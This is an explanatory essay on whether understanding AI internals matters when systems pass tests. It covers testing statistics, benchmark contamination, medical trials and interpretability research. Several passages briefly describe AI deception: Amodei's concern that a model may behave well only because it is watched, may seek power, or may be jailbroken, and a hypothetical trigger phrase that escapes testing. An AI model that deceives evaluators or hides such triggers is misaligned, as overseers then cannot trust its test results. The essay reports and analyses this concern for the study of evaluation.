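# Whether understanding the internals of an AI system matters when it performs well on tests

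## The question and the two main positions

Modern AI systems learn their behaviour from data, and their developers usually cannot explain how a particular system reaches its answers. They rely mostly on behavioural evaluation, which means giving the system chosen inputs, such as exam questions or medical scans, and scoring its outputs. Judging a system only in this way treats it as a black box, even if its internals are open to inspection. Some people hold that a black box which matches a skilled human on good tests needs no further explanation. Others hold that nobody should trust such a system with anything important before knowing how it works. Some scientists care less about trust than about the understanding itself.

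### Training and testing a neural network

Nearly all the systems in this dispute are neural networks. A neural network consists of simple units in layers. The bottom layer takes in data, for example the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes numbers upward. Each unit in the next layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, which is the strength of that connection, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum. For a unit with three inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ the output is

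f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights, b is one more adjustable number, and f is a fixed rule such as "replace anything below zero with zero". This output is the unit's activation. The top layer's activations are the answer, perhaps a probability of 0.83 that a mole is cancerous.

The weights typically start as random numbers, so the first answers are useless. Developers then feed in examples whose right answers they know. After each batch, an algorithm measures the error, calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have reduced it, and adjusts the weights accordingly. After a very large number of these adjustments, the network gives mostly right answers. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, begin their training in the same way, by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed,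 while the activations differ with every input. The weights and activations together are the model's internals.

A large network can memorise its training examples, so a good score on those proves little. Developers therefore set aside some examples, called the held-out test set, and never train on them. The score on this set shows whether the network has learned something that works on new examples. Developers usually split one collection at random, so the training and test examples come from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of inputs in the same proportions. Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives an example of a flaw this test can miss. If basketballs are the only orange objects in a collection of photographs, a network may learn to label everything orange a basketball. It will still do well on the held-out photographs, because the only orange objects in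 those are also basketballs.

### Why the builders cannot read the result

A programmer can point to the line they wrote to make a button work in ordinary software, but nobody writes the weights of a neural network. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research helped make today's networks possible, told CBS News (2023), in *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton*, that people had designed only the learning algorithm, which he compared to designing the principle of evolution. When the algorithm is applied to data, it produces a complicated network that is good at doing things, but nobody understands exactly how it does them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

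A developer can print every weight in a network, and every activation for any input, but the numbers aren't labeled with what they do, and a particular fact isn't stored in a particular place. In Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016), the machine-learning researcher Pierre Baldi compared this to human memory. He said the first digit of your phone number is probably spread over multiple synapses, near the other digits, and no well-defined sequence of bits encodes it.

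Single units are not much easier to read. Dario Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that researchers at Anthropic, the AI company he leads, found a few units in language models that responded to one recognisable word or concept, but that the vast majority responded to an incoherent mixture of many. The researchers call this superposition, and they think it happens because a network can represent more concepts than it has units if the concepts share them. Later methods partly separated the concepts, and Anthropic identified over 30 million of them in one mid-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may hold a billion or more.

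### Turing's game and Block's table

The idea of judging a machine by its behaviour alone is older than any of these systems. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden man and woman and tries to tell which is which. A machine then takes the man's place, and it does well if the interrogator misidentifies the players as often as before. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions. He counted success in a machine's favour but did not treat failure as evidence that it couldn't think, since a machine might fail because it thinks very differently from a person.

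Turing wanted the imitation game to admit machines whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they worked. He expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He also knew that observing a machine from the outside can reveal little. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its response to a number not yet tried.

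Thirty-one years later the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued that no amount of good conversation could settle whether a machine is intelligent. He imagines a test that lasts an hour. People can type only finitely many different conversations in that time, so a large and clever team could in principle list every one in which the second speaker's remarks are all sensible, and store the list in a machine. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on until the hour is up. Every reply makes sense, but Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because people thought of all its replies beforehand.

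Block claims only that some kinds of inner process rule out intelligence, however good the output is. One of his examples is a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is only copying each one's moves to the other board. Block does not require a thinking machine to work the way people do. If we met Martians who behaved as we do and then learned that their minds ran on different principles, he says, it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

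The obvious objection is that the machine would be impossibly large. Block takes an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows a hundred sentences in an hour-long conversation. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine need only be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute it. The definition could be repaired by requiring the machine to avoid such an explosion of possibilities, as the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon thought intelligence must. But anyone who adds that requirement accepts Block's point, because it concerns what happens inside the machine.

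Block stipulates two systems that are alike in all their actual and potential behaviour. If a hospital or a bank knew this of two real systems and cared only about results, it would have no reason to prefer one to the other. But in practice nobody observes potential behaviour. A tester sees some thousands of answers and has to guess at the rest, so the internals can matter even to someone with no interest in whether machines think. For example, an engineer who knew that a system was a table of hour-long conversations would know something that the transcripts don't show, which is that the system has no replies after the first hour.

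### Hinton's defence and Amodei's demand

Hinton defended the use of unexplained AI systems in 2018, when he and the physician David Naylor were urging doctors to adopt AI. The University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* recounts how he answered the black-box worry. He wrote a "2" on a piece of paper and asked what made it a two. People who are pushed will name some features, he said, but he could then show them handwritten twos with none of those features. Radiologists likewise reach judgements without knowing exactly how, and the reasons they give afterwards need not be the ones that led to the judgement. On this argument, a network whose answers cannot be explained is no worse in that respect than the expert it assists. The article adds that patients and their families mostly want a diagnosis to be accurate and timely, and it cites a 2017 Stanford study in which a network identified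 cancerous skin lesions as accurately as trained dermatologists did. Neither man proposed using such tools unchecked. Naylor thought it wrong to demand randomised trials for most of them, but said that hospitals must validate them carefully and assess their effects.

Hinton's position does not reflect general confidence in AI. In the 2023 interview he repeated that we know no more about what goes on in a complicated network than in a brain. By then he was also warning that AI systems might take over from humanity, and more recently he told AFP that perhaps one per cent of work on AI goes into making it safer. Yet in that same interview he named health care as an area where AI would do almost entirely good.

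In his April 2025 essay, Amodei calls the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" and traces several dangers to it. Developers cannot rule out harmful behaviour they cannot predict, and they discover a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, only when somebody happens to find it. He worries most about deception. Anthropic tests its models by interacting with them, but he argues that outward behaviour is unreliable evidence of whether a model is deceptive, and compares relying on it to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. He expects AI systems to become central to the economy and national security, and considers it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work".

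Amodei wants something like an MRI scan for models, a check-up likely to reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, along with other faults. His essay says Anthropic's goal is that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His own forecast is more cautious. He thinks it likely that such methods will reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. He does not say how anyone would count a model's problems to tell whether the tools had caught most of them. He also openly states a commercial interest, since Anthropic hopes to sell to industries that especially value explanations. In 2026 Barez and colleagues still described a gap between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it, and thought it unclear whether current methods are good enough to deal with the failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

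Neither Hinton nor Amodei thinks that anyone can explain a large network. They disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. Hinton's reads medical scans, and a test can measure its accuracy fairly directly because in many cases a biopsy or the course of the disease later shows whether it was right. Amodei's is a general system that acts with a good deal of autonomy, and its makers can't rule out that it behaves well because someone is checking. That is the fault that worries Amodei, and it could itself produce a good test score.

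### Three separate questions

Arguments about black boxes often shift between three questions: whether the system is intelligent, whether people can rely on it, and whether they have learned anything from it. The answers can differ. Block's table is not intelligent, but it would be perfectly dependable for an hour. Hinton thinks today's chatbots are intelligent and do understand, but he does not find that reassuring.

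Lipton points out that the case for relying on a model depends largely on what "trust" means. If it means only confidence that the model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and an explanation would serve no purpose. This is Hinton's position in its purest form. It is weaker when the test differs from the real task, because the accuracy figure then doesn't measure performance on the real task. Lipton adds that a user may care which cases a model gets wrong as well as how many. If a model fails only where humans also fail, handing it control adds no errors, but a model with the same score that fails on cases humans find easy still needs human supervision.

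Even if a model never made a mistake, people might not learn anything from it. Suppose a network trained on old mammograms predicts breast cancer very accurately from features that no doctor has noticed. A woman might then have to decide about surgery without knowing what her risk factor is, and doctors would understand the disease no better than before. The Google biophysicist Michael Tyka complained to Scientific American that what such a system learns is "baked into the network, rather than into us".

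Reliance takes up most of what follows, and learning from a system has a section of its own.

### Degrees of understanding

"Knowing how it works" can mean anything from knowing which parts of the input mattered to knowing a great deal more. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student in robotics, was training a neural network to steer a Humvee, using examples of his own driving. It seemed to work until the vehicle swerved at a bridge and he had to grab the wheel. After a long series of tests with different images, he found that the network had been using the grass at the roadside to locate the road, and the bridge had no grass. This was enough to explain the failure, and Pomerleau discovered it by varying the inputs, without tracing the computation inside the network.

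A further step is to know what information the network holds between input and output, and a step beyond that is to know how it uses that information. Amodei describes a case where researchers traced how a model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. The internal representation of Dallas activates one for Texas, and Texas together with "capital" activates Austin. This shows that the model went through an intermediate step and did not just recall a stock answer, but it explains only one small piece of behaviour. By 2025 researchers had worked out only a small number of such pathways, largely by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

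The most demanding kind of understanding is being able to follow the full computation. In Lipton's strictest sense of transparency, a person could take the input and the weights and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. Only small models can meet that standard, whatever their type. Decision trees have a reputation for clarity, but one with enough branches is harder to follow than a compact neural network. Nobody can step through the calculations in a radiologist's head either, and nobody proposes to do so by hand for a network with billions of weights. Anthropic's 2027 goal is much less demanding, since a tool might detect most of a model's problems while leaving most of its computation unexplained.

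## What a passed test proves about later use

The argument for using a network that reads scans as well as a doctor infers how it will perform on later scans from how it performed on the tested ones. Statisticians have a standard way of making this inference that requires no knowledge of the system's internals. The tester decides what counts as a failure, draws n cases at random from the mix the system will be used on, and counts how many the system fails. The proportion of failures in the sample is an estimate of the true failure rate, which the tester would find by running every case in the mix.

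Tests measure common errors well. If a network misreads 300 of 3,000 scans, its true error rate very probably lies between 9 and 11 per cent. A hospital whose doctors misread 15 per cent of such scans has good reason to think the network makes fewer mistakes. Failures too rare to appear in the test are harder to assess.

### The rule of three

A system that passes all n cases may still fail sometimes, because a low failure rate often produces a clean run by luck. The test can only show how high the rate could be before a clean run would be surprising. If the system fails on a proportion p of cases, it passes any one case with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, a result counts as surprising if its probability is below 5 per cent, so the highest rate compatible with a clean run is the solution of

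(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, a system that passes 3,000 cases without a failure could still have a failure rate of up to 0.1 per cent. If people use it ten million times a day, it could fail up to 10,000 times a day. The true rate may be far lower, but the tester can't tell from this result. The tester would need 30 million cases without a failure to lower the bound to one failure a day.

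The 5 per cent is how often the test gives a misleading result. The chance that a system with a clean record is below the bound also depends on how good the system was likely to be before the test, so it is not necessarily 95 per cent. For example, a developer who tests twenty versions, all with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, should expect about one to pass all 3,000 cases.

The calculation also assumes that the grader can tell a failure from a success. If the grader overlooks half the failures, the bound doubles, and if it can't recognise some kind of failure, a larger test will not reveal it. Graders do make mistakes. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) reports an error in a common program for scoring language models, which had been marking only about 70 per cent of a mathematics benchmark's own reference solutions as correct.

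### Very rare failures

Civil aviation usually requires critical systems to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for thirty years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

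The same year, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculated how long it would take to check such a requirement by testing. Software failures arrive at random because the outside world supplies inputs in an unpredictable order, even though software doesn't wear out and a program either handles a given input correctly or doesn't. The formula above therefore still applies. In their example, a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight fails on average once in ten billion hours. A tester running one copy would wait over a million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

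Fixing faults during testing does not shorten the testing enough. Butler and Finelli examined a program that failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target reliability, and the last would take about 340,000 years of running to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later fix prevents fewer failures. They cite data from large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and testing can rule that out only through another long run without failures.

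Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what a clean record says about the future. For an observer with no prior opinion about a program, who has watched it run for t hours without failing, the chance that it survives another s hours is

t / (t + s)

So after t hours without failure, the chance of another t hours without failure is only 50 per cent. An observer who wants 99 per cent confidence can predict failure-free operation for only the next t/99 hours, or about ten hours if the system has already run for a thousand without failing.

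An observer who already had strong grounds for confidence could conclude more from a passed test, but would need evidence for that confidence. Suppose a company's development method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all of its n previous projects. By a similar calculation, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes still leave a one in twelve chance of failure. Knowing a system's structure does not necessarily provide the evidence either. A mathematical proof about a program applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Engineers can also run several separately written versions and take a vote among their outputs, but Butler and Finelli point out that the benefit depends on the versions failing independently, and no feasible experiment can confirm that at these levels of reliability.

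Driving poses a less extreme version of the same problem. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance autonomous cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover it. If the cars do sometimes kill people, but 20 per cent less often than human drivers, reliably showing the difference would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same fleet. Injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles, or two months of driving, would show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

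The aviation figures apply only partly to AI. Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that receives inputs slowly in use but that testers can run quickly. If it handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to about sixteen months. Flight control doesn't qualify because it takes ten or more inputs a second. Chatbots and networks that read scans come much closer, and developers can run many copies of either in parallel.

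In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini write that engineers can now simulate far more testing than in 1993, so doubts about the test set-up and the judging of answers matter more. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. A developer could generate a billion conversations to test a chatbot, but something has to judge them all, and they may not resemble the conversations real users will have.

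### A change in the mix of inputs

The rule of three assumes that the test cases come from the mix met in use. If the two mixes differ, there is still a limit on how much the error rate can change. Let P(x) be the share of input x in the test mix, Q(x) its share in use, and e(x) the probability that the system fails on it. The error rate is Σ P(x)e(x) under test conditions and Σ Q(x)e(x) in use, so the change is

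Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) e(x)

Since e(x) lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when the system always fails on the inputs that have become more common and never on the others. It then equals the total of all the increases in share. Every increase comes with an equal decrease elsewhere, so that total is half the sum of all the differences, a quantity known as the total variation distance:

|error in use − error in test| ≤ ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|

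The distance between the test mix and the mix in use can be thought of as the proportion of the test mix that one would have to replace to obtain the mix in use. Suppose a hospital tests a network on images from its only scanner and finds an error rate of 1 per cent. It then buys a second scanner whose images look different, and 30 per cent of its scans now come from that machine. The distance is 0.3, which allows an error rate in use of up to 31 per cent. The rate could also stay at 1 per cent if the network handles the new images equally well.

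When failures are rare, a slight change in the mix of cases can matter more than the size of the test. After 3,000 cases without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 per cent. If the mix in later use is a distance of 0.01 from the test mix, the bound rises to 1.1 per cent. Ten times as many cases from the old mix, again without a failure, would lower that only to 1.01 per cent.

The bound is also hard to use, because calculating the distance requires knowing the new mix. A tester who knows the new mix well enough to draw cases from it can test the system on those cases. If only the proportions of familiar kinds of case have changed, the tester can calculate the new error rate from the rate for each kind. For example, if the network errs on 0.5 per cent of routine scans and 5.5 per cent of emergency scans, and emergencies rise from 10 to 40 per cent of the total, its overall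 error rate rises from 1 per cent to 2.5 per cent, provided that the scans within each group stay the same.

Neither calculation is possible if the mix is unknown. Samples help little, because two long texts or two photographs are almost never identical, so two collections from the same source can seem to have nothing in common. The distance also ignores whether a difference affects the system's performance. Making every image very slightly brighter could push the distance close to its maximum of 1 without causing any extra errors.

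Shen (2022) writes in *Trust in AI* that people can estimate a system's performance directly when they have plenty of samples from the conditions of use. Otherwise, they have to infer it from less direct evidence, such as results on other data or proofs about the model's design. Littlewood and Strigini had found the same problem in conventional software, where nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another.

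### Test items that leak into training

Language models learn from text collected across the web, which may include published tests and their answers. If it does, those tests are no longer held out, and a high score on them may reflect only memorised answers.

To measure how test problems in training data affect scores, Schaeffer and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of a test of 5,000 competition mathematics problems. With up to ten copies, the models solved hardly more problems than models trained on clean text, but at around a hundred copies their scores jumped to the maximum. The researchers then reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers. The gains disappeared in both cases, so the models had memorised the solutions rather than become better at mathematics.

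Barez and colleagues cite this research as evidence that even one copy of a test can inflate performance. That is true of the models' loss, a measure of how badly they predict the text of the reference solutions. A single copy lowered almost all the models' loss below the level the researchers estimated training without the test could ever reach, but it did not noticeably raise the number of problems solved. The models had at most 344 million weights, far fewer than commercial ones, and it is hard to say how many copies would affect those. Larger models gained more from a given number of copies, but extra training on fresh text weakened the effect.

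Test questions can also leak into training data by accident, sometimes in large numbers. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, an August 2026 paper on training models to reason in a language with little available text, reports that 175 of the 450 questions in its own logic test shared a sequence of thirteen words or word fragments with the training data. The test and part of the training data came from the same pool of problems. The original check had skipped that pool because the people who built the check assumed the pool was used only for testing. Removing the leaked questions changed scores by 0.7 to 22.2 percentage points, depending on the version of the model, so the leak could have distorted comparisons between versions as well as their individual scores. Searching for shared sequences also misses paraphrases, which are especially likely in translated tests.

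A leak amounts to an extreme change in the mix of inputs, because the model has already seen the test problems and its users will mostly bring new ones. A larger leaked test has the same problem. The remedy is to write new questions after training or to keep the test private.

### Forecasting failures that the test did not find

The rule of three counts all clean answers equally, but some are closer to failure than others. Language models generate words partly at random, so a request refused today may succeed on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these small probabilities to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model produces a given harmful output, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They then measure how quickly the highest probabilities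 rise as the number of queries grows, and extend that trend to larger numbers of queries.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the most dangerous of 100 queries succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and the tenth most dangerous once in a million. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −9.2 and −13.8, so going from the worst in ten queries to the worst in a hundred shrinks the logarithm by a third. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase shrinks it by the same fraction. The worst of 10,000 queries would then succeed about 1.7 per cent of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 6.5 per cent. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

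They checked the method on sets of queries large enough to reveal the right answer. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 per cent of cases. Across all the sizes they tried, the figure was 72 per cent. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword. A smaller experiment searched whole answers for such keywords. There, they forecast whether any query would produce a keyword more than half the time, and were right in three cases out of four.

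This method improves on counting failures and needs only the model's outputs and their probabilities. (Other researchers estimate rare outputs from the weights, and a later section compares that approach with sampling.) But its forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, whereas popular models receive billions a day. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same mix as the test, so it does not cover attackers who adapt to the model's refusals. Most importantly, it assumes that the trend continues beyond the test. If a model misbehaves only when it sees one particular phrase, and no test query comes close to that phrase, the measured probabilities will not indicate the risk.

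### Evidence from use

Defenders of testing can reply that it can continue after a product is released. Each use is then a test case drawn from real use, so a company can begin with a few users, watch for failures and expand gradually. For a system with ten million uses a day, one day without failures would lower the rule-of-three bound to three failures in ten million uses. Kalra and Paddock recommend a similar approach for self-driving cars, with pilot studies before wide release and rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that cars which improve on public roads might save more lives overall, although public anger after a crash could stop the industry.

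Self-driving taxis show how much evidence of safety can be gathered without explaining the networks that drive them. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that taxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, had covered 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (Slashdot, 2026) gives the reduction as 82 per cent, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. Chance cannot explain a gap of that size. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (TechSpot, 2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million of Waymo's miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

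The evidence is much weaker on deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, a record of that length would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed to show that the taxis are no deadlier than human drivers. The comparison is also rough, because the human rate dates from 2013 and covers every kind of road and vehicle, including motorcycles.

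Evidence from use depends on people noticing failures. Crashes are hard to miss, but a patient may never learn that a chatbot's advice was wrong, and a missed tumour may take years to show. The evidence also goes out of date, because users and their tasks change and, as Barez and colleagues note, results from before a model update describe a previous version. Jones and colleagues suggest applying their forecasts to live user traffic, which would let a company revise them as usage changes and perhaps act before a predicted failure occurs. This would still not detect a model that behaves well only when its inputs suggest that someone is checking, a possibility that a later section examines.

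Gradual release makes most sense when people can survive and correct the failures it reveals. A company can apologise for a bad answer and fix the model. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, the company needs confidence before the first one happens. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a thousand days without failure give 99 per cent confidence in only the next ten. Engineers sometimes avoid the problem by designing systems so that no single program has to be that reliable. Littlewood and Strigini describe British nuclear guidelines under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however well it had done in tests. A plant that needed greater safety had to get it from separate protection systems.

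## The case for accepting a black box that has been well tested

A clean test record is limited evidence, but people rely on such evidence all the time. Doctors prescribe some drugs that work in ways nobody understands, and patients accept the judgement of specialists who cannot explain how they reached it. Defenders of black boxes argue that a network with an equally good record should not have to meet a higher standard.

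### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and how it works is still uncertain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used such cases to argue against a general rule that medical AI must be explainable. He called a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones "simply a lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) used the same phrase against him in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*.

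London also thinks careful medical trials are often more trustworthy than the theories behind the treatments. Engineers can justify a bridge's design from theory because they know nearly all the causes that matter and can calculate their effects. Doctors know far less about disease, and about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes as much breast tissue as possible, because they believed it made cancer less likely to return, but a series of trials showed that it didn't.

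The heart-rhythm drugs encainide and flecainide are an even starker case. After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Doctors thought that these beats could lead to sudden death, and that drugs which suppressed them would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested this idea in the late 1980s. The researchers first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, and only then assigned the patient at random to the drug or a placebo. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), the report on these two drugs, gives the deaths over an average of ten months:

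| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

There was about one extra death for every 21 patients who took the drugs, and the researchers stopped this part of the trial early. Doctors could see that the drugs suppressed the extra beats, as the theory predicted, but the drugs also did something else that killed patients. In 1991 the researchers still did not know what it was, but they could conclude without knowing it that the drugs were dangerous.

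Ordinary experience with the drugs had not revealed the danger either. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990), an article in a cardiology journal, reports that earlier records of more than 3,000 patients on the two drugs had shown no sign of it. Many heart patients die anyway, so without a placebo group it is hard to tell which deaths a drug has caused.

CAST supports London's view that a good trial can outweigh a good theory, but it also shows how much depends on what the trial measures. If the researchers had counted extra heartbeats instead of deaths, the drugs would have passed. A network's accuracy at reading scans could be a similarly poor guide to how patients fare. Hatherley and colleagues point out that the benefit depends on what doctors do with the network's answers, and that doctors may avoid a system they do not understand. They think a less accurate system that doctors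 can understand might sometimes leave patients better off. A trial comparing patients' health under the two systems could show whether they are right, so their objection supports better tests as well as explanations.

London himself asks for extensive testing. He would restrict each system to the specific decisions for which researchers have confirmed its accuracy. Researchers would also test it on data from varied settings, then compare it with current practice in trials that measure patients' health, and keep auditing it after release. Much of the evidence at the time fell well short of this. Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* describes a 2019 review that covered 69 studies and found that medical networks did as well as health professionals, though few of the studies had compared the two on the same data.

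### Carrying a trial's result to other patients

A trial shows what a treatment did to the people who took part. The arthritis drug benoxaprofen did well in trials on people aged 18 to 65 and then killed a number of elderly patients. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013) argue in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* that doctors should have suspected the danger, because the liver breaks down benoxaprofen and frail old people's livers work less well.

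The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Daniel Steel argue that knowledge of mechanisms can justify applying a result from one group to another. Cartwright's example is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which provided extra food for mothers and young children and taught mothers about diet. Severe malnutrition fell by at least a third among children aged six months to two years. A similar programme in Bangladesh achieved little. In rural Bangladesh men did the shopping and mothers-in-law often ran the household, so the programme taught people who did not make the decisions. Other family members also often ate the extra food. A planner who knew why the first programme had worked might have foreseen these problems.

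Steel describes a difficulty he calls the extrapolator's circle. To know that a mechanism is the same in a new group, researchers seem to need to study that group so thoroughly that the original study becomes unnecessary. He proposes comparing only the stages at which the two groups are likely to differ. For example, aflatoxin, a poison from mould, causes cancer much more readily in rats than in mice. Rats, mice and humans all convert it into the same first product, but mice then neutralise that product very efficiently, while rats and humans do not. Comparing this one stage suggests that rats are the better guide to the danger for people.

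Howick and colleagues doubt that this often works. Researchers rarely know all the relevant mechanisms, as CAST showed, and a mechanism found in the laboratory may not operate in the same way in patients. In laboratory tests, the herbal remedy St John's wort speeds up enzymes that break down many drugs and steroids, but a clinical study found that it did not lower levels of certain steroid hormones. Some drugs even have opposite effects in different people. For example, some epilepsy drugs can cause seizures. Howick and colleagues also argue that Steel's example does not escape the circle, because it relies on human studies that make the rat studies redundant. This criticism seems too strong. By their own account, some of the crucial human evidence came from blood samples, which could not show whether aflatoxin causes cancer in people, so the rat studies still added evidence.

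They accept that knowing the mechanism sometimes helps doctors choose a treatment. Aspirin benefits patients after a stroke from a blocked artery but may harm them after a stroke from a burst one, and a brain scan shows which kind a patient has had. More often, they think, knowing the mechanism gives doctors a reason for caution. Caution also requires much less knowledge than confidence does. One relevant difference between old and young livers is enough to make a doctor hesitate, but to be confident that a drug is safe for old people, the doctor has to rule out every other difference that might matter.

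AI is easier to test safely than drugs are. A hospital that buys a new scanner can run its network on a few thousand of the new images without endangering anyone, whereas trying a drug on frail patients puts them at risk. But the hospital cannot test the network on conditions that have not arisen yet, and any knowledge of how the network works would be more valuable in those cases.

### Experts who cannot explain themselves

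Hinton's argument about the handwritten "2" has some experimental support. *Verbal Reports on Mental Processes* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 shoppers were asked which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned its position when they explained their choice, and when asked about it directly, almost all of them denied that it had mattered.

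Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords hanging from a ceiling. The cords were too far apart to reach one while holding the other. When people got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and typically within 45 seconds they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier had first shown some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them said that it had helped and that the swinging cord had not.

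People's explanations may come from general beliefs about what influences them. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, students read an extract from a John Updike novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Removing a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported. But 86 per cent of those who read the description said it had increased the impact, and students who read the version without it predicted much the same effect.

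These studies do not show how often people are wrong about their own reasons, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which they expected mistakes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misread the stockings study because they misidentify what introspection is supposed to reveal. Even so, it is hard to argue that an expert's stated reasons reliably record how the expert reached a decision.

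Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, conclude that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard. A judge gives reasons for a ruling, but nobody expects a description of what went on in the judge's brain. Zerilli and colleagues think people should have a right to an explanation when a machine makes a decision about them, and they want that explanation to name the considerations that counted, as ordinary human explanations do. They see little use in a technical account of the system's internals.

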